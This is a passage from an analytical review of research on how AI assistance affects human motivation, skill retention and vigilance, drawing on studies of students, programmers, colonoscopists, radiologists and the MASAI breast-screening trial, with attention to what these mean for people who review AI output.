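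*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites several studies in which students were more motivated while AI help was available. In one eight-week trial, Chinese university students who used Duolingo and similar tools felt both more motivated and more in control. Suqing Wu's participants felt the opposite while using ChatGPT. A plausible reason is that a language app makes students do the exercises themselves, while ChatGPT writes the email for them. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* likewise found that a passive role in early creative work can reduce both satisfaction and quality.

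An experiment by Nikolova and colleagues (2026) suggests that AI can lower V even for people who never use it. They showed 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands three slogans encouraging people to drink more water (Brookings, *When people think AI did the creative work*). They told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had, then invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own. About 26% did, but the share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the AI group. That group's rating of how meaningful the task was also fell slightly more than the other group's, by 0.07 standard deviations.

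People in that experiment seem to have cared a little less about contributing. They hadn't lost a tool or missed any practice, and they don't seem to have been intimidated by the AI's ability, because they rated the same slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they carried the AI label. But contributing was one small voluntary act, and a reviewer whose job is to check AI output has other reasons to make an effort.

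### A learned expectation of answers

People who have received a dozen answers on request may come to expect the next one. Working then seems like a waste, since the answer will arrive anyway. This raises A in the rule, because not working seems to have no downside. Liu and colleagues suggest something like this in their abstract, writing that AI "conditions people to expect immediate answers".

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone who has AI help adopts its answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning, as opposed to handing over a specific step, such as a sum. People also become less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). If surrender becomes a habit, people should do badly as soon as they lose the chatbot.

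Shaw and Nave's second experiment allows a rough check, which shows no sign that a habit carried over from using the chatbot. Each participant faced one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point among seven. The 257 people without time pressure got it right 46.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The test is weak, though. The two groups came from different experiments and were recruited somewhat differently, and the typical participant had asked the chatbot about only one or two puzzles before losing it. Most people in the fraction experiments had a longer run of help.

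The third experiment shows that people can still make an effort when they have a reason to. Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. This group solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% for people who got neither pay nor feedback. They also rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often (42.3% compared with 20.0%). A higher V should have these effects, though feedback may explain part of them. Everyone in the experiment had access to the chatbot, so the results can't show whether pay closes the gap with people who never had help.

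If people give up sooner because they have learned to expect an answer, that expectation should weaken as they work through problems without getting one. Three unaided problems are too few to show this. With 20, if the gap in skip rates between people who had help and people who didn't stayed the same to the end, that would be evidence against this explanation.

### Experiments that would separate them

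Three changes to Liu and colleagues' study design would separate the explanations better than paying participants for accuracy would. The table shows the difference in skipping that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Terms changed | Warning just before help ends | Test the next day | Different task after help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sense of time | E up | Gap remains | Gap fades | Unclear |
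| Poorer self-knowledge | p down | Gap remains | Gap remains | No gap |
| Missed practice | p down, E up | Gap remains | Gap mostly remains | No gap |
| Irritation | E up | Gap shrinks | No gap | Gap remains |
| Contrast | V down, A up | Gap remains | No gap | Gap remains |
| Learned expectation | A up | Gap shrinks | Unclear | Unclear |

Some cells in the table are unclear because the explanations are vague. For example, people might come to expect answers when working on fractions, when using the chat window, or when doing any work on a computer, and nobody has specified which.

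Liu and colleagues gave only a vague warning at the start. A more explicit early warning might lead people to use the chatbot to learn, which would shrink the gap even if missed practice causes it. A warning after the last aided problem would come too late to change how they use it, so it would mainly affect irritation and any conscious expectation of help.

Contrast has the best direct support so far as a cause of lost motivation, because Suqing Wu's team found that motivation dropped even when the task changed. Missed practice probably explains much of why the AI group got more fractions wrong. It is harder to say whether it also explains the skipping. The reading experiment suggests that missed practice isn't the only cause, because its five questions offered little to learn.

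The most useful next experiment would combine the two tasks Liu and colleagues used. Some people would do fractions with a chatbot and others by hand, and then everyone would answer reading questions alone. If the chatbot group skipped more questions, neither missed practice nor poor knowledge of their own ability at fractions could be the reason. If both groups skipped equally often, the explanations based on contrast and irritation would be less plausible.

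## Loss of skill over weeks and months

The experiments on persistence tested people within minutes of taking away their AI help, so they can't show whether AI leaves anyone less able a month later. Longer studies can, but many of them concern learners, who may fail to gain a skill because a chatbot did their exercises for them. For example, a new code reviewer who has always had AI help may never learn to judge code. This differs from deskilling, in which an experienced reviewer loses a skill she already had. There is fairly good evidence that AI can hold learners back. The evidence that it erodes the skill of experienced people is mixed and comes mostly from one medical procedure.

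### Learning less with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on learners. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics under one of three arrangements (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). Some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and similar resources. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum, and the students also took an exam without AI.

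*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study under its earlier title, reports that during practice, GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the control group and GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group. These percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as the control group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

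The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that answers harm learning and hints don't, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, which GPT Base lacked. The tutor students scored more than twice as high as the control group during practice, but they learned no more than students with a textbook. Someone who sees only the work a person does with AI will therefore tend to overrate what that person can do alone. The same happened on a smaller scale in the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, where people's rate of correct answers was about 6% higher with AI than it was later without it.

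Two of the mathematics researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, later ran a longer experiment on chess with Stefanos Poulidis. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes how more than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks on an app that matched them against an engine of about their own strength. At critical positions, the app told students that there was a best move to find, and it gave feedback after they moved. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%.

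*When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later. Irritation at losing the button should have passed by then, so missed practice is a more likely cause. Students with the button missed practice partly because they completed fewer training games. They also came to rely on the button more over time, which a ten-minute experiment could not detect. They used it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three to four moves, although they told interviewers they knew that overusing it would hurt their learning.

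Because both groups in the chess experiment had AI help, it can't show that the students with the button would have learned more without any AI. Glessmer (2026), in notes on the paper, reports that both groups learned more than students who had no access to the app. Those other students were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the button reduced the app's benefit without leaving students worse off than if they had no app. When asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, students with the button most often chose "no tips" (40%).

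Programming is closer to oversight work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the task significantly faster. The effect on quiz scores is a d of 0.74, larger than any that Liu and colleagues found right after a session of help, but with only 52 people the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

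How much the engineers learned seems to have depended on how they used the assistant. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. Debugging is the part of programming most like review, because both involve working out why code that looks right is wrong. People who write code by hand have to track down their own mistakes, which is the practice a future reviewer needs. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who handed over their debugging may already have been struggling. The quiz also followed a single task, so it can't show whether they would have caught up after a month with the library.

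AI assistance can sometimes improve learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers, access to an assistant raised 211 undergraduates' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who asked the assistant for explanations benefited most, whereas those who had it write for them did not keep their gains once they had to work alone. This result may differ from the others because of the task. The undergraduates had to learn about a topic and write an essay on it, and a clear explanation helps more with that than with fractions or debugging, which people learn largely by doing them.

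Two workplace studies that Yao summarises also did not find a simple loss of skill. Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers. Afterwards, on a task without AI, senior lawyers who had been using AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had been using it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that during outages of a call centre's AI assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, though speed is a poor measure of a conversation's quality.

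Studies that cover years are observational and can't establish cause and effect. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick debugging retries. Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had reached in-person contests that ban AI. The link among ordinary users is small, and AI may not explain it, because people who practise on problems that are too easy for them would show the same pattern and also improve slowly.

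*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like those on mathematics and programming do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. It also describes research that ran for several weeks and tested people before and after they had AI help. Their accuracy before the help did not detectably improve from session to session, but their accuracy on new items immediately after it got worse over the weeks. If this holds up, the drop that Liu and colleagues found after one session may grow with repetition, even in people whose ability looks unchanged at the start of the next session.

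### The fall in detection in Poland

Before chatbots, the usual example of deskilling was the airline pilot who relies on automation and gets worse at flying by hand, a worry that goes back to Bainbridge. Studies of pilots continued into the 2010s, including one by Haslbeck and Hoermann in 2016. More recently the debate has centred on colonoscopy, partly because clinics already record how often each doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

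*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic so that doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

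Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about a third (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed, but these clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They went from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or with less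 time.

The later patients also included a larger share of men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were slightly younger overall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, and the odds ratio barely changed. They could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the records gave no reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. She also points out that Budzyń and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether the later patients who had unaided procedures were selected purely by chance.

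During the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found without it before it was introduced. A busier clinic or healthier patients would lower both the aided and unaided rates, but a loss of skill could also lower both if the software made up for only part of it.

The number of adenomas per affected patient is more informative. Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. It should have fallen if doctors had become less likely to notice each adenoma, because they would have found fewer in the patients who had several. The average may have held steady because fewer of the later patients had adenomas, or because doctors rushed some examinations and did the rest as carefully as before, which would be a lapse of effort rather than skill. The comparison is imprecise,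 since the interval allows for a fall of about a third of an adenoma per patient.

Most of the decline also came from two clinics. Their combined detection rate fell from 34.6% to 24.6%, while the rate at the other two fell from 22.3% to 19.7%. These two clinics had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance. This regression to the mean can explain why they fell most, but it poorly explains the overall decline, because clinics that had started unusually low should have risen.

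Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, as Osmani remarks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This description fits lower persistence better than deskilling. The study lacks withdrawal times, which would have helped to separate the two.

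In a letter published under the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can count on the software to point out growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This is sensible while the software is on, but it leaves the doctor less practised at scanning when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) likewise classes the finding as a "signal" and not as something demonstrated.

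### Two studies that found no decline

Yuichi Mori, a senior member of the Polish study's team, also worked on the Norwegian study that did not find the effect. That study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were not. Together they did 5,013 procedures. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

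Among the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the software and 27.2% after it, an odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Among the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% after they lost it. Their odds ratio for after versus before was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

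The inexperienced doctors' figures are harder to interpret because their patients changed. By the last phase, the median age had risen from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease had fallen from 26% to 15%. Doctors in this study found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes should have raised the detection rate. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for which doctor did each procedure but not for these changes, so it may hide a modest decline. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

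*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The centre had detection software in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 aided procedures with the same number of unaided ones on similar patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

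The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up when a doctor does better than a reference rate and down when the doctor does worse. In unaided procedures, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept a higher rate afterwards. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

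Every doctor in the study had access to the software in some rooms, so its results can't show how they would have developed without it. Many might have improved anyway over three years, which could have offset a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* therefore goes too far in calling the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also notes that developers of the software were on the study team.

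The matching may also have left differences between the patients. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the aided group. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to a critical letter, Okumura's team attributes this imbalance to unmeasured differences between the patients. The team argues that the cancers were large, about 2 cm on average, so the software is unlikely to have affected whether doctors found them. But if the matching missed differences that large, it may have missed others that affect how many adenomas there were to find.

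### Why the results may differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53, excluding novices |
| Unaided procedures analysed | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When doctors worked unaided | Before AI, then on days between AI days | Before AI, then after its removal | Throughout, in rooms without AI |
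| Doctor must find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma of any size |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues favour timing as the explanation. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect is a habit of waiting for the software to point things out, it might fade after a few weeks without the software. It would then not show up in the Norwegian results, because the experienced doctors averaged about 170 procedures each in the last phase, and a dip in the first 20 would hardly change the overall figure. A reviewer who has AI help on most days but not all is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

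The choice of measure could also matter. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, and found no change in the number of advanced adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more. If doctors who get used to the software mainly stop noticing very small growths, the change would show up only in Budzyń and colleagues' count.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied too little on the detection software to lose skill. It did not help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it and ignored it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the software, but on average about 17 months separated their procedures in the first phase from those in the last, and ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss of skill. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stayed level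 after their first 300 colonoscopies.

The difference between the Polish and Norwegian studies may need little explanation, because their intervals for experienced doctors overlap. The Polish study is compatible with odds ratios from 0.53 to 0.89 and the Norwegian study with 0.76 to 1.12, so a true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both. For a doctor who initially finds growths in 28% of patients, this would mean a fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, or 20 to 50 more patients in every thousand leaving with no growth found. A rough test comparing the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could account for the difference. This comparison treats the two studies' measures as equivalent, which they aren't.

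The intervals may also be too narrow, because they should reflect the number of doctors as well as the number of patients. Three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the rise is based on only 47 procedures. A group this small can't show how the typical doctor responds, let alone whether a minority is at serious risk. The Polish data can't show this either, because although most doctors got worse, many had done too few procedures for reliable individual figures.

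### Trainees who learned with AI

People who start out with AI may still benefit from it when they later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Poland, three trained with detection software and three without. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. The study looked at each doctor's first 1,000 procedures without AI.

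The doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The relative difference was larger for sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%). One plausible reason is that the software shows trainees many examples of what to look for as they appear on the screen.

With only three doctors on each side, however, the result is weak evidence about training in general. The published interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, was calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent, but they were divided among six doctors who may have differed from the start. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. Given that spread, two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points even if all six doctors had trained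 in the same way.

The doctors who had trained with the software also took longer to withdraw the scope, by 0.8 minutes on average. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training had taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. If they are right, AI help left these doctors more willing to keep looking, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. But withdrawal times were missing for 38% of procedures. The recorded times also ran to the end of the examination, so they presumably include the time spent removing growths, and doctors who found more growths would have taken longer anyway.

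## Less checking and more deference while help is present

The colonoscopy studies measured how doctors performed with their software switched off, but most reviewers who use AI will have it in front of them. It then matters whether they still look properly and can reject a wrong answer. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with mammograms. In many of these experiments, people checked automated systems too little or followed bad advice. Yet in a large randomised trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers and did far less work. Both findings can hold because a team can gain more from what the AI catches than it loses from what the AI misses.

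### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Their 40 participants worked on a simple PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic routine that watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

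After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with a variable one. Operators have a reason to keep checking a routine that keeps changing, but once it has behaved the same way for 20 minutes, they think they know what to expect.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the routine's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So they could spot the failures, but missed them in the full simulation because the tracking and fuel tasks competed for their attention. This suggests that a programmer who approves an agent's commands while busy with something else is more likely to miss a failure than a reviewer who is only reviewing. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's separate worry about long, quiet watches.

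In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that when several tasks compete for attention, people withdraw it from the one that the automation seems to be handling. Experts do this as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that automation bias also depends partly on attention, since people who accept a wrong suggestion may not have taken in the evidence against it. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion.

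### Deciding when to stop looking

Anyone who searches an image or a document for errors must eventually decide that there is nothing to find. Vision researchers call this point the quitting threshold. It is a small-scale version of persistence, and it depends on how often errors occur.

In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but up to 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the explanations for this "low prevalence effect". Some misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it by mistake, but many remain when people can correct these mistakes. Eye-tracking showed that in most misses, people had stopped searching before their eyes reached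 the target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that rarity also makes people demand more evidence before they call something a target. The effect persisted when experimenters slowed everyone down by making them wait before answering.

Quitting a search early is sensible up to a point. In the earlier rule for when people keep working, p was the chance of success. For a searcher, p depends on the chance that there is still something to find, which falls the longer they look without finding anything. If targets are rare, that chance starts low and soon becomes too low for looking to seem worth the effort.

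The size of this effect in professionals is less clear. In UK breast screening, under 1% of mammograms show a cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancers to a clinic's normal work over six months, and readers missed more of them than they did in a test where cancers were common. But Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence hardly affected how well readers detected abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures. A study of more than a million screened women found that cancer detection did not fall as readers spent longer on the task. Knowing what a missed cancer means for the patient should make radiologists slower to quit than a volunteer looking for a picture of a tool.

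### Targets that the computer does not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) highlights suspicious areas of a medical image. To test its effect on quitting, Kunar and colleagues taught 24 people without medical training to recognise one particular cancer, which the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. In the main condition, 100 of the 5,000 images (2%) contained the cancer. Red boxes simulating CAD surrounded the cancer in 60 of these images, appeared in the wrong place in 20, and were absent from the other 20. Boxes also appeared on about a quarter of the healthy images.

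In a later pair of experiments, Kunar and colleagues made the task more realistic by asking people to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table gives the share of cancers that people missed when 2% of images contained one. The figures without CAD come from separate groups of 24 people who never saw boxes.

| Task | No CAD in use | CAD marks the cancer | CAD marks the wrong place | CAD marks nothing |
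|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Any of eight masses | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

In the simpler task, people with computer-aided detection (CAD) missed unmarked cancers more than twice as often as people without it. They also spent less time on unmarked healthy images, about 0.67 seconds compared with 0.93, which is consistent with ending their search early. Averaged over all 100 cancers, they missed 11.5%, so CAD did not help overall. The comparison is imperfect because people with CAD viewed five times as many images in which cancers were rare, which may have made them more bored.

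Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance, but people could have missed these cancers without being careless. Only 20 of the 3,750 unmarked images contained a cancer, odds of about 1 to 187, compared with 1 to 49 for every image seen without CAD. A searcher who finds targets at a steady rate, as in Lijo's model of checking, might quit once the odds that a target remains fall to a fixed level. If the odds start 3.8 times lower, she quits sooner and her miss rate is 3.8 times as high. Someone who misses 10.2% without CAD would then miss about 39% of the unmarked cancers, more than the 25.8% that participants missed.

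If this is right, any good assistant will cause part of the problem. The better it is at marking errors, the rarer errors become among the items it leaves unmarked, and the less reason a reviewer has to keep searching those items. Whether she stops too soon depends on how serious the consequences of a miss are, and participants in this experiment faced none for missing a cancer.

The harm did not recur in the harder task, where people with CAD missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers and people without it missed 20.0%. But people with CAD were also much more willing to report a mass. They reported one on 32% of the unmarked healthy images, compared with 13% of healthy images for people without CAD. Being more willing to report a mass reduces missed cancers even if people search no better, so the lower miss rate isn't good evidence that CAD was harmless here.

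Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used eye-tracking in another artificial task modelled on breast screening. Earlier work had found that people are more likely to miss a target if CAD has missed it. Drew and colleagues found that this effect was larger when targets were rare. It did not appear with interactive CAD, in which the reader consults the computer about particular places instead of seeing all its marks at once. They suggest that the way older systems display their marks may help explain why several large studies found no improvement in cancer detection at clinics that used CAD.

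### Where experienced readers look

These volunteers were not radiologists, so a study of ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience, is more informative. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their eyes also settled less often and for less time in these cases when they used AI.

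This is a large drop among experienced people, and each reader was compared with herself. However, the study had only ten readers and 60 examinations, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic.

The eye movements are also puzzling. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. But readers can't know in advance whether the AI was right to leave an image unmarked. If the lack of a mark made them stop searching early, they should have looked less at healthy images too. Perhaps readers without AI linger on a suspicious spot, while readers with AI notice the same spot but assume it is harmless because the AI didn't mark it. Healthy images have fewer such spots, so the lack of a mark would shorten the search less. If this explanation is right, the lack of a mark worked like wrong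 advice, and the readers' problem was closer to automation bias than to complacency.

Help doesn't always make people look less. In the same study, readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study of colon scans in which CAD drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner and led them to spend more time on each scan. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that in *Influence of AI Decision Support*, an eye-tracking study of 12 breast radiologists from 10 institutions, AI improved the radiologists' accuracy and helped them devote more attention to suspicious areas. The studies are consistent with each other if AI mainly moves attention towards whatever it marks, which helps when the mark is right and does harm when the error is elsewhere.

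### Following a wrong verdict

Some systems give a verdict as well as marking a place on the image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond when the verdict is wrong, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them grades that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

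| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment compares wrong advice only with right advice, so it can't show how much worse they did than they would have with no advice. For example, if inexperienced readers would have graded 60% correctly without advice, about 40 of the 60 points in the first row would be harm from wrong advice and the other 20 would be benefit from right advice.

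The figures show that the less experienced readers combined the advice with their own judgement badly. The suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 images, or 70%. Weighted accordingly, the two columns give an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers and 64% for moderately experienced readers, so both groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. Very experienced readers graded about 71% correctly, about the same as copying every suggestion would have achieved.

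Dratsch and colleagues' fake AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Both facts limit how far the results apply to ordinary practice. Rarer errors would also be harder to notice in the records. If the AI were wrong on one image in 50 and inexperienced readers behaved the same way, they would grade 78.5% of images correctly overall, and their near-total failure on the wrong suggestions would lower that average by only about one percentage point.

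People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Training people about AI is an obvious remedy. Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who had unaltered suggestions, so the training did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group. Like the study by Dratsch and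 colleagues, it also had no group that worked without advice.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

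Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis fits Diagnostic Imaging's report that the readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped well with false marks. It fits less well with Kunar and colleagues' study, where volunteers doing the harder task reported masses on 47% of healthy images with a false mark. Perhaps a mark is easy to check only for someone who already knows what a healthy image looks like.

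### Better overall, worse where the AI fails

The best evidence that AI help can improve review is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the AI-supported arm sent about 90% of examinations to a single reader, who also had AI help. This resembles confidence-based routing, except that a person still looked at the easy cases.

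Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with 44% less reading. The extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding them doesn't show that readers missed fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include many that readers overlooked. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase of more than about a fifth with AI is unlikely. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

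MASAI deserves more weight than any of the reader experiments for judging whether AI improves breast screening. It took place in a working clinical service, where cancers were as rare as usual and readers knew that real patients depended on them. It has not measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Results outside the trial are similar. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while readers' workload fell by a third. Neither study randomised women, but their agreement with MASAI makes it unlikely that the Swedish trial's result was a fluke. Sánchez also cites two randomised trials of colonoscopy in which detection software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 9 and 14 percentage points.

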